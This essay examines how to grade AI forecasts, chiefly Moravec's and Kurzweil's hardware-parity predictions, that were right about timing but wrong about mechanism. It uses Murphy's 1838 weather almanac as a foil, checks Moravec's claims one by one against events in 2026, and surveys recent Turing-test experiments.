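# Scoring AI forecasts that were right about timing but wrong about mechanism

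## Brain-hardware forecasts and why they are hard to grade

In the 1980s and 1990s, a few writers on computing tried to predict the year in which machines would match human intelligence. They estimated the brain's processing power, plotted how much processing power a fixed sum of money had bought since about 1900, and extended the line until it reached that estimate. A forecast that dates human-level artificial intelligence this way is a hardware-parity forecast. The best known came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. His line reached the estimate in the 2020s, and the machines he had in mind were robots.

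The machines that drew the world's attention in the 2020s were language models, which have no bodies. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text, and they reason well and write both prose and computer code. Robots are more limited. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes general-purpose humanoids working in a care home in 2036.

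In a rare 2026 interview, Moravec, then 77, said that AI was broadly on track and would not take long. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he also admitted misjudging the mechanism. He had pictured advanced AI as a program made of modules, each with a function that somebody had coded. He had not expected neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, to get so far so fast.

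The essayist Gwern Branwen compiled *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* in April 2026, after a journalist had secured an interview with Moravec, and had language models do much of the drafting. Two of the questions concern how to grade his forecast. One is which part of it was "genuinely right" and which part "accidentally right". The other is whether Moravec would be "a failed forecaster or a successful theorist" if human-level machines came twenty years late but he was correct that they would succeed humanity.

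### The forecasters

Moravec came to forecasting from robotics. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a camera-carrying robot that took about five hours to get through obstacle courses under the control of a large computer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. He then ran Carnegie Mellon's Mobile Robot Lab, and in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial robots that navigate by sight. He set out his forecast in *Mind Children* in 1988 and returned to it a decade later in *Robot*. Moravec thought the hard part was the unconscious computation behind seeing and moving, and that intelligence would follow from enough processing power, as Huxiu recounts. Much of the field in those years hoped instead for an elegant algorithm that would produce intelligence on a small computer.

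The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats cheap computing as one case of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance speeds up the next. In a Scientific American essay, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020. He also expected that by 2029 engineers would have largely mastered the software by scanning brains and copying how they work. Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates are not independent, because Kurzweil's curves drew on Moravec's. The source list for Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* includes Moravec's table of computers and *Mind Children*.

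In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### From the retina to the 2020s

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and Moravec's own field had programs that did a similar job. A human retina sends the brain about a million signals at a time, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal. The sum is then

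1,000,000 signals × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 million instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS for short. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS.

That figure scales up from the retina by size, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes at the same density. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what clusters of about a thousand neurons do together, rather than a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain. His total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one.

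Moravec checked his brain figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did chess work worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth. Moravec gave no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the check shows only that two rough numbers are compatible.

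Moravec's date depended on price as well as computing power. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 already came within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Nobody would use one to imitate a single person when, as Moravec put it, "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. From that trend, Moravec predicted that computers good enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

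Sceptics could object that half a century of work had produced computers barely equal to insects. Moravec answered that the field had hardly begun, because AI researchers had worked on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. He said the money for each machine had shrunk as fast as computing got cheaper.

In these calculations, the date depends surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computer power doubles at a steady pace, a tenfold error in that estimate shifts the date by a little over three doublings, which is three or four years if power doubles annually and under seven if it doubles every two years. In *Mind Children*, Moravec used 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure, and his projection reached that level about forty years later, in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's figure in Scientific American was 20 million billion calculations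 a second, two hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used half that and got 2023. The brain estimates therefore differ by a factor of up to 2,000, while the dates differ by about a decade.

The pace of doubling matters far more. Personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997, which left them about twenty doublings short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. They would reach it around 2017 if their speed doubled every year, and around 2037 if it doubled every two years.

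Even a correct date for the hardware does not establish when the software will be ready. Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and gave a separate date for the software. Moravec's university home page, *Hans Moravec*, included the line "Fully intelligent robots before 2050", which set a deadline about two decades after his date for the hardware. Anyone grading either man has to decide which of his dates was the forecast.

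### A right date from a false theory

Weather forecasters faced the same difficulty long before computers. Patrick Murphy, a Cork man living in London, believed that the moon and planets govern changes in the weather, and he published an almanac with a forecast for every day of 1838. His entry for 20 January read, "Fair, and probably the lowest degree of winter temperature". That day was so cold that the Thames froze over, according to *Murphy's law* in The Irish Times. Victoria Carroll writes in *The Man With The Weather Eye* that people crowded the booksellers and Murphy made a small fortune.

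A forecast's timing is the date, or range of dates, that it gives for an event. Its mechanism is the forecaster's account of how the event would come about: what drives it, by what technical route, at whose expense and in what order. Murphy was right about the date, 20 January, but his mechanism was false.

A forecaster can be right about one part of a mechanism and wrong about another. The driver is what the forecaster thinks sets the pace. For Murphy that was the motion of the moon and planets. For Moravec it was cheap computing. In *Power and Presence* (1998), his summary of a chapter of *Robot*, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The route is how the predicted thing arrives and what it looks like when it does. If Murphy had added that the frost would come on an east wind after a week of snow, that would have been a route, and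 a reader could have checked it without deciding whether the moon affects the weather. In an AI forecast, the route includes the kind of system people build, such as robots that acquire perception first and reasoning later.

A resolution criterion is the rule that settles whether, and when, the event has happened. Murphy was careless about his. His entry refers to winter, which spans two calendar years, whereas Carroll says he announced the coldest day of the coming year. The entry names no town or thermometer, and because it says "probably", a miss would not clearly have counted against him. This probably mattered little to his customers, since the Thames froze. People can argue much more about whether a looser phrase such as "human-level intelligence" applies.

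Partial credit is a grade between full success and failure, for a forecast that is right in only some respects. According to The Irish Times, Murphy's almanac entries for 1838 were partly right on 168 days and wrong on the other 197. An unknown reader checked the predictions for accuracy and left notes in a surviving copy, which appears in the University of London's *Patrick Murphy (1782–1847) The Weather Almanac for the Year 1838*.

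### Four questions for a grader

Grading a hardware-parity forecast means deciding what to score, what test to use, how much credit to give, and how much the score should affect trust in the forecaster now.

Even Murphy's grade depends on what is scored, since his forecasts look impressive for one day but poor over the year. Moravec and Kurzweil made claims about brains, computer prices, software and robots, often on the same page, so an admirer and a critic can each accurately quote a sentence that supports their view.

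The test is harder to define than it was for Murphy, because no instrument measures human-level intelligence. One grader might accept a machine that passes for a person in written conversation, while another might require one that can clean a kitchen it has never seen. The two could agree on every fact about today's machines and still disagree about whether they have reached human-level intelligence.

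These forecasts would be easier to grade if they included probabilities, which can be scored with formulas. Moravec's 1998 paper gives no probabilities for its dates. Kurzweil's essay comes closest to an error bar when it says, about a date in 2055, that he "may be off by a year or two". So the grader has to decide how large an error in timing still counts as correct, and how much credit to deduct when a forecaster was right about the driver but wrong about the route. The grader also knows the outcome already, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable than it was.

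Londoners who bought the almanac after the great frost put great trust in Murphy because he had been right about one cold day. Robert Fitzroy, the former captain of HMS *Beagle*, was judged more harshly. As head of Britain's new Meteorological Department, he collected daily observations by telegraph and, from 1861, used them to produce forecasts for the newspapers. In 1866, after his death, an official report found that his forecasts were supported "neither by science nor by experience", and the service closed. Carroll adds that weather prediction then passed back for a time to Murphy's successors. The report's judges had considered both the soundness of Fitzroy's theory and his record of results, while Murphy's customers had considered only a small part of his record.

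Moravec is still making predictions. He told his interviewer that people will not be able to constrain neural networks, because nobody codes them in full, and that humanity will eventually have to make way for its machines. Whether these predictions deserve extra weight because they are his depends on exactly what he got right before.

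## What the forecasters wrote, claim by claim, and what had happened by late 2026

Moravec published forecasts for thirty years and kept changing them. The dates people quote today come mostly from *Mind Children* in 1988, a 1995 interview in Wired, a 1998 paper on hardware, and *Robot* in 1999. Those texts contain several claims that can come true or fail separately: what computing would cost, when a machine would match a person, which abilities would come first, what robots would do in each decade, how engineers would build them, and who would pay.

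| Subject | What Moravec forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 (written in 1988); 100 trillion for the same price before 2030 (written in 1998) | The 1988 figure arrived early. Graphics cards come close to the 1998 figure, and ordinary processors do not |
| Date of humanlike ability | A freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040 | Unresolved |
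| Order of abilities | Chess and theorem proving early; movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last | Right about theorem proving and movement, largely wrong about conversation |
| Robots by decade | Minds like a lizard's by 2010, a mouse's by 2020, a monkey's by 2030, a human's by 2040 | Robots missed 2010 and 2020; the later dates are open |
| Technical route | Programs that learn from examples at a central site, then go out as copies; perception first, reasoning joined on last | Central training and copying happened. Neural networks did the learning, and reasoning came before capable bodies |
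| Who would pay | Buyers of cheap robots; nobody would spend a costly machine on imitating people | Companies spent billions on computers for AI |

### The price of computing, and the 2010-or-2028 dispute

Readers still argue over one sentence in *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second. If computing kept improving at its old rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed "before 2010" and a $1,000 personal computer "by 2030". In online debates about AI forecasting, some critics have taken the supercomputer date as his forecast of human-level AI, which would mean that he had failed by 2010. Others cite the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028, from page 68 of the book. Still others hold that he was predicting only when the hardware would arrive.

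Moravec's later accounts are evidence against reading 2010 as his date for human-level AI. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that *Mind Children* had put off humanlike performance to "ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years", which again means 2028. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he dated the same $10,000 machine to "about 2020 or 2030" and said that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely to him. If he doubted that any AI laboratory would get such a machine, he was hardly forecasting human-level AI on one by 2010. His memory of his own forecast deserves some suspicion, but he wrote the preface in 1998, before anyone could have called a forecast for 2010 a failure.

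The arithmetic also supports him. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) put the improvement in machine calculation at a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold in a little under seven years. A drop from $10 million to $1,000 takes four such falls, or about 27 years, and 27 years before 2030 is 2003. The supercomputer and the personal computer are therefore two points on the same price curve. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, as Moravec reported that April. His supercomputer forecast was about hardware, and it came true six years early.

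The preface to *Mind Children* does not make clear whether 2028 was a date for AI or only for the computer. "Humanlike performance" sounds like a claim about what the machine can do. But elsewhere in the book, Moravec described a robot that would work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038, with perception and movement about as good as a person's and far better reasoning. The reading that best fits both passages is that he expected a personal computer with the brain's computing power in about 2028 and a humanlike robot roughly a decade later.

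By 1998 Moravec had raised his forecast for what $1,000 would buy from 10 trillion operations a second to 100 trillion, to match a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He had originally scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. In *Robot* he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, can do about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, so it came close to his target several years before his deadline. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* calls his earlier forecast "remarkably accurate".

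The comparison makes Moravec's forecast look slightly better than it should. He took his figures for recent computers from benchmark suites, which time how fast a machine runs a range of programs, as he explained to the reviewers of his 1998 paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. On ordinary programs, a $1,000 computer still falls far short of 100 million MIPS. Moravec did not plot top speed, but it is probably the more relevant figure, because the programs that matter most in today's AI consist largely of that kind of arithmetic.

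### The date for a humanlike machine

Moravec's dates had already moved before 1988. In a 1978 article for the science fiction magazine Analog, he argued that a crash programme costing billions of dollars might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years by wiring together millions of microprocessors. When nobody took up the idea, he offered twenty years and a computer costing several million. *Mind Children* gave forty years and a $10,000 computer. A decade later, *Robot* gave forty years again, but for a $1,000 computer. In the preface, Moravec explained the last change by saying that his estimate of the difficulty had risen slightly and that faster hardware had partly offset the rise.

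Hal Finney, a programmer who followed these debates, noticed the slippage at once. In *Re: Hans Moravec* (Finney, 1999), a message to an online discussion list, he compared the 1988 dates for supercomputers and personal computers with the new date of 2040 and concluded that Moravec had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years in about ten years. "This is not a very encouraging rate of progress", he wrote. The thirty-year figure counts the 2010 supercomputer date as a forecast of AI, which it was not. The ten-year figure is fairer, because Moravec wrote "forty years" in 1988 and again in 1998. His date for humanlike robots slipped by only about two years, from roughly 2038 to 2040.

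From the mid-1990s, the predicted date for a robot with human-level intelligence stayed at 2040. A machine-written abstract of *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), the Wired interview, gives 2010 for universal robots capable of complex work, 2030 for fully conscious machines and 2040 for human-level intelligence. The description of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) predicts that machines will reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and surpass people by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots* (December 1999), Moravec gave 2040 for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". The line under that article's title was more cautious, predicting that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

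Moravec's 1999 forecast requires a machine that moves freely as well as one that thinks. No machine met that description in late 2026, and the 2040 deadline is more than thirteen years away, so the forecast is unresolved. Software has advanced much faster than robots. In a November essay, *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) describes how AI went within a few years from widely used chatbots to agents that can discover new results in mathematics, and found no fiction from before 2017 that clearly anticipated this. The same month, in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reported that the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responding to recent progress in automating AI research, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, to start in 2027. That estimate is also a forecast, so it cannot settle Moravec's,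 but informed people can now regard 2040 as late, which almost nobody did in 1999.

### Lizards by 2010

Moravec planned for robots to develop through the same stages as animals. He worked out the computing power needed to match the brains of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, then read the dates off his curve of computer power. The abilities and computing power in this table come from *Rise of the Robots*, which gives years only for the lizard and the human. The years for the mouse and the monkey follow from the preface to *Robot*, in which each generation lasts a decade.

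| Robot's mind | Computing power | What the robot would do | Date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, such as dusting, delivering packages or taking out the garbage, by following a fixed program | 2010 | Missed |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Adapt to its surroundings and learn from success and failure | 2020 | Missed |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world and learn skills by imitation | 2030 | Open |
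| Human | 100 million MIPS | Form abstractions and generalize, with the help of reasoning programs | 2040 | Open |

In 1991 Moravec predicted that the first universal robots, the "lizard" generation, would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He expected them to clean bathrooms, tune up cars, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. They would not be able to adapt, so if one banged its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff, its owner would have to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. The mouse robot, due by 2020, would lower a numerical weight on whatever action had led to the collision, until it learned to chop with the other hand.

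No such robots had appeared by late 2026. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, from the spring of that year, describes robotics as still "confined to the factory". In October, MIT Technology Review wrote that the best robots were still highly likely to fail at unfamiliar tasks. Moravec's lizard-stage robots were supposed to handle almost any simple chore once someone had written the program, so a robot that fails in an unfamiliar kitchen has not reached even that stage. His 2020 prediction also failed, because the mouse robot was to be a lizard robot that could also learn.

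In 1998 Moravec admitted that *Mind Children* had one big miss among its near-term projections: mobile robots to help around the house had not appeared. Companies had built machines that followed prearranged paths, but customers did not want them. "But, this time for sure!" he wrote, and predicted factory vehicles that could find their way through unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum cleaners by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. The slides for his December 2000 talk, *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, moved the vacuum cleaner to 2010 and the universal robot to 2020, although the talk's abstract still put the vacuum cleaner around 2005. The universal robot missed its new date as well.

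The vacuum cleaner forecast has the widest range of possible grades. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, three years before Moravec's first date, but the early Roomba built no map and changed course when it bumped into things. The home cleaner in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) has cameras on all four sides, maps the house in three dimensions, empties and recharges itself at a dock, and avoids mishaps for years. In his 2026 interview, as Huxiu recounts it, Moravec said that his current Roborock was the first robot vacuum to meet the hopes he had in the 1980s. By his own standard, the machine came about two decades late.

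Slow hardware does not explain these failures. High-end desktop computers had reached about 1,000 MIPS in 1999. Even if their speed had then doubled only every two years, the slowest pace Moravec considered, they would have passed 40,000 MIPS by 2010, at least eight times what his lizard-level robot needed. Moravec wrote in his December 1999 article that it would count against him if robots with enough computing power to match the whole human brain still lacked some animal or human skills. The failure of a lizard-level robot does not quite meet that test, but it is the same kind of evidence, and it weighs against the claim that robots' abilities follow their computing power.

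The economist Robin Hanson had raised this possibility when he reviewed the paper in 1998. Many AI researchers, he wrote, chose problems that they thought were limited by knowledge rather than computing power. If they were right, he argued, there was no particular reason for AI ability to track computer speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He expected robots to build up that knowledge in stages, much as animals had. Language models got theirs from text that people had already written, but robots had no comparable stock of recorded touch and movement. This may be a large part of why robots fell behind.

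### The flooded landscape

Moravec's best-known statement about the order in which machines would gain human abilities is a metaphor in the 1998 paper. He compared human skills to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power was water slowly flooding the landscape. He wrote that the water had reached the foothills and, at the current rate, would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

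Some of this had already happened when Moravec wrote. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov the year before, and in 1996 a program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. So Moravec deserves little credit for placing chess and theorem proving at the water's edge, but more for claiming that physical skills would take machines the longest to master. In late 2026, agents find new mathematics while the best robots still have trouble with unfamiliar tasks, which is about the gap his picture implies.

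Social interaction does not fit Moravec's predicted order. He expected machines to converse "as intelligently as any human on any subject" once AI had mastered the hardest human skills, the highest peaks in his flood metaphor. Conversation came much sooner. According to Yu, billions of people now interact with AI every day. Moravec himself spends much of his retirement talking to ChatGPT about nuclear energy and starship design. His sentence is about talking intelligently on any subject, and current systems do that well enough to put the order in doubt. The order is easier to defend if social interaction also includes reading a face or knowing when to leave the room, because AI has only partly mastered social interaction in that broader sense.

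Moravec made a related mistake about common sense. In *The Universal Robot*, he grouped it with perception and movement as abilities in which computers of the day were a million times less capable than people. He wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected robots to learn to simulate the rooms they worked in, which would give reasoning programs the tidy facts they lacked about things like knives and countertops.

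In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec imagined asking a monkey-level robot why there were candles on the table. The robot would consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, then reply that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. A language model can easily explain why somebody might put candles on a table, without ever having handled one. The understanding Moravec forecast for about 2030 has arrived, at least in words, before the dusting and fetching he forecast for 2010.

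### Half of the technical route

Moravec's 1998 paper describes something closer to modern AI than his later admission of error suggests. He noticed that as computers got faster, programs learned more and programmers wrote less. The good character-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser, Sphinx II, learned to recognise words by training on hundreds of hours of volunteers' recordings.

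Moravec also argued from biology. An insect's genome is large enough to specify how each neuron connects. A human has 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, so he inferred that most of the human brain begins as regular structure that learning then shapes. He saw the same pattern in robot software. People wrote all of it by hand when it filled a few hundred thousand bytes, but by the time it filled tens of millions, most of its content came from examples.

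From this he concluded that the learning would happen at the factory, because one machine can copy what another has learned, while animals have to learn individually. Big computers there, perhaps with a thousand times the power of anything that would fit in a robot, would work through large sets of training examples. They would reduce the results to "efficient programs and arrays of settings" and copy these into huge numbers of cheaper machines. With chat services in place of robots, this is a fair description of how AI companies now work. They train a model once, at great expense, and then run many copies of it. "Arrays of settings" is also a reasonable description of the numbers in a trained neural network.

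Moravec did not think that neural networks would supply those settings. In 1991 he listed "neural nets" among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic. Each, he wrote, had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. In 1998 he told a reviewer in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets seem to be much superior for robots". He reasoned that the brain has to make do with masses of very slow components, while a robot has fast serial processors and so need not copy the brain's design. The chips that now run modern AI do vast numbers of small calculations in parallel, which is closer to the arrangement he thought robots could avoid.

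Moravec neglected neural networks even though Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, Huxiu reports. Moravec told his interviewer in 2026 that the work had looked to him like a cargo cult building a bamboo control tower to bring in real aircraft. He thought the builders were copying a structure they did not understand. Hinton did not know enough about the brain to model it accurately, but the networks worked.

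In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected the human-level robot to combine a monkey-level robot with reasoning programs, which would be far more sophisticated descendants of theorem provers and expert systems (hand-written rule programs that imitate a specialist's judgement). Modern language models do not descend directly from those programs. They learned reasoning, language and common sense together from text. So Moravec was right that machines would learn centrally and share the results, but wrong about what kind of system would learn and what it would learn from.

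One of Moravec's smaller ideas also came true in altered form. He thought that an owner might slowly train the mouse-level robot by saying "good" and "bad", with each word adjusting the weights on its recent actions. Companies now use people's judgements of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour, though mostly before they release the model. Yu included human feedback among the five main features of how AI was actually built, a list he used to grade science fiction.

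### Who paid for it

Moravec's belief that nobody would use a very expensive computer to imitate a person was reasonable in 1998, given what AI researchers had spent on computers until then. In the mid-1960s they had used machines worth $10 million, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). By the 1970s they were using $1 million machines, by the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the 1990s personal computers costing a few thousand dollars, so the price that mattered was that of a cheap computer.

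Hanson asked why, if computing power set the pace, employers shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year and the price of computing halved annually. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach full AI in year 20. If their employers kept only ten researchers and gave each a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be powerful enough in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the trial and error. Even if they could, he thought the results might not become affordable for several more years, since few uses were worth $10 million a year.

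That last step assumes that each AI does one job at a time, like an employee. Moravec's account of central training, in the paper under review, gives a reason to doubt this. If a company spends $20 million on a computer and a million customers use copies of what it learns, the computer costs $20 per customer. The copies still need hardware to run on, so cheap computing remains important, but the company no longer has to recover the $20 million by replacing one person. Moravec described how training could be shared but left this saving out of his economic argument.

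Moravec told Hanson that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, which would speed up the work somewhat. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2019. But Moravec looked to robots for most of the money. He hoped intelligent robotics would soon start to grow into an industry much bigger than the information industry of the 1990s, with each improvement paying for the next. The investment boom that followed was in computer chips for AI. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* puts it at many billions of dollars, and it came while robotics was still largely a factory business.

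### Moravec's own verdict

New York magazine published its interview with Moravec, *Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?*, in July 2026. Accounts of it in other languages differ on how he thinks his forecast is doing. Huxiu quotes him as saying that things are broadly on track and will not take long. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* for Gizmodo's Spanish edition, reports that Moravec thought progress was even faster than expected and that the turning point might come sooner than many people imagine. "On track" is the safer reading because Huxiu quotes him, though in translation, while Handley paraphrases. A remark that it would not take long could easily have become "faster than expected" in a paraphrase.

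The accounts also leave it unclear which forecast he was grading. Handley presents his answer as a reply to a question about the 1988 prediction and gives the predicted date as 2028, while Huxiu places it in a general conversation about where AI is heading. Being on track for a brain-sized computer in 2028 is a much weaker claim than being on track for a humanlike robot in 2040, and his robots' record so far supports only the weaker claim.

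Moravec still sounded surprised that Hinton's ideas had produced machines that pass for human in conversation. He did not claim much credit for his foresight, saying that sometimes one just gets lucky. Huxiu does not record which part he thought was luck.

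## How the choice of test decides whether a forecast came true

A forecast of "human-level machines in the 2020s" would have passed some tests of computing power and of conversation by late 2026, but none that requires a robot to do the housework in an ordinary home. Many people remember Moravec and Kurzweil for roughly this forecast, though Moravec dated only the hardware to that decade and expected the humanlike robot by 2040.

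### Computing power per $1,000

Even a test of price and speed depends on what the grader decides to count. MIPS, the unit in Moravec's 1998 paper, counts instructions, which are the small steps of an ordinary program, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing it with another. Makers of graphics cards usually count floating-point operations instead, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts, typically stored in 32 bits (binary digits). The same chips can run much faster at low precision, on numbers of 16 or 8 bits, because shorter numbers need less circuitry.

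Whether Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card matches the brain's computing speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the estimate used for the brain. The card can do 80 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and about 660 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain was about 100 trillion, so the card falls a fifth short at 32 bits but is more than six times as fast at 8 bits. *Hurtling through 2026*, which checks a set of AI predictions against events up to August 2026, uses a rough figure of 1,000 trillion for a ten-year-old's brain, which the card doesn't reach at either precision. Kurzweil's figure in Scientific American, 20,000 trillion, is thirty times the card's 8-bit speed.

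The result also depends on how the price is counted. At $1,599, the card delivers about 50 trillion 32-bit operations per second per $1,000. American consumer prices rose by about 80% between 1998 and 2022, so the card cost roughly $890 in 1998 dollars, which raises the figure to about 90 trillion. Neither calculation includes the cost of the rest of the computer.

The 32-bit figure is safer to use than the 8-bit one, though still generous. Language models run almost as well on short numbers, which is a reason to count 8-bit operations. But Moravec rated older machines by their performance on ordinary programs, so switching to 8-bit numbers for the newest machine multiplies its rating by eight just by changing the unit. That equals four and a half years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months.

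A home computer could pass this test and still be unable to run the AI that people have in mind. *Hurtling through 2026* roughly estimates that a leading model does 0.4 trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). To produce 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, the model would need 20 trillion operations a second, which the graphics card could supply. But the model would also need several times the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

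### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in 1950. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that Turing meant it as a thought experiment, since he kept changing the players and never specified a controlled trial. Turing left most of the details open, so anyone who wants to run the test has to choose the judges, the length of the conversation and the pass mark.

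*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with modern language models. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. The interrogator chatted with the human and the machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A typical round contained only eight messages.

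The interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they chose the real person. They took Meta's LLaMa-3.1 for the human in 56%. The prompt told both models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the prompt told them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background information but no character to play, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa-3.1's to 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

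Jones and Bergen do not think the persona prompt undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a language model without any would simply admit to being an AI. That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but the models knew the aim of the game and still could not reliably work out for themselves how to seem human.

The choice of judges mattered too. A model passed if its score was not significantly below 50%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed with the Prolific interrogators, scoring 42%, but failed with the students, scoring 28%. This rule makes small experiments easier to pass. GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games with the Prolific interrogators, and the same share of about 110 games would have been a fail. The 73% result does not have this weakness because it is well above half.

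Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a replication with 15-minute games because five minutes is a short time to question anyone. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of 150 games.

In a Finnish replication, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) addressed the complaint that researchers had coached the machine. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They expected Finnish judges to identify the machine, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. But 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 took the machine for the human, and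 three were unsure. Many took slang as a sign of a human author, which on average led them to the wrong answer.

The Finnish result comes from only 36 games, so it is statistically compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, so the conversations were not really long.

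None of these experiments tested the machine's intelligence very hard. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of their five-minute games, while 61% of games included small talk. Interrogators who picked a candidate because it did not know something gave some of the most accurate verdicts. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

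### The bet for 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass a Turing test before the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than those of the recent experiments.

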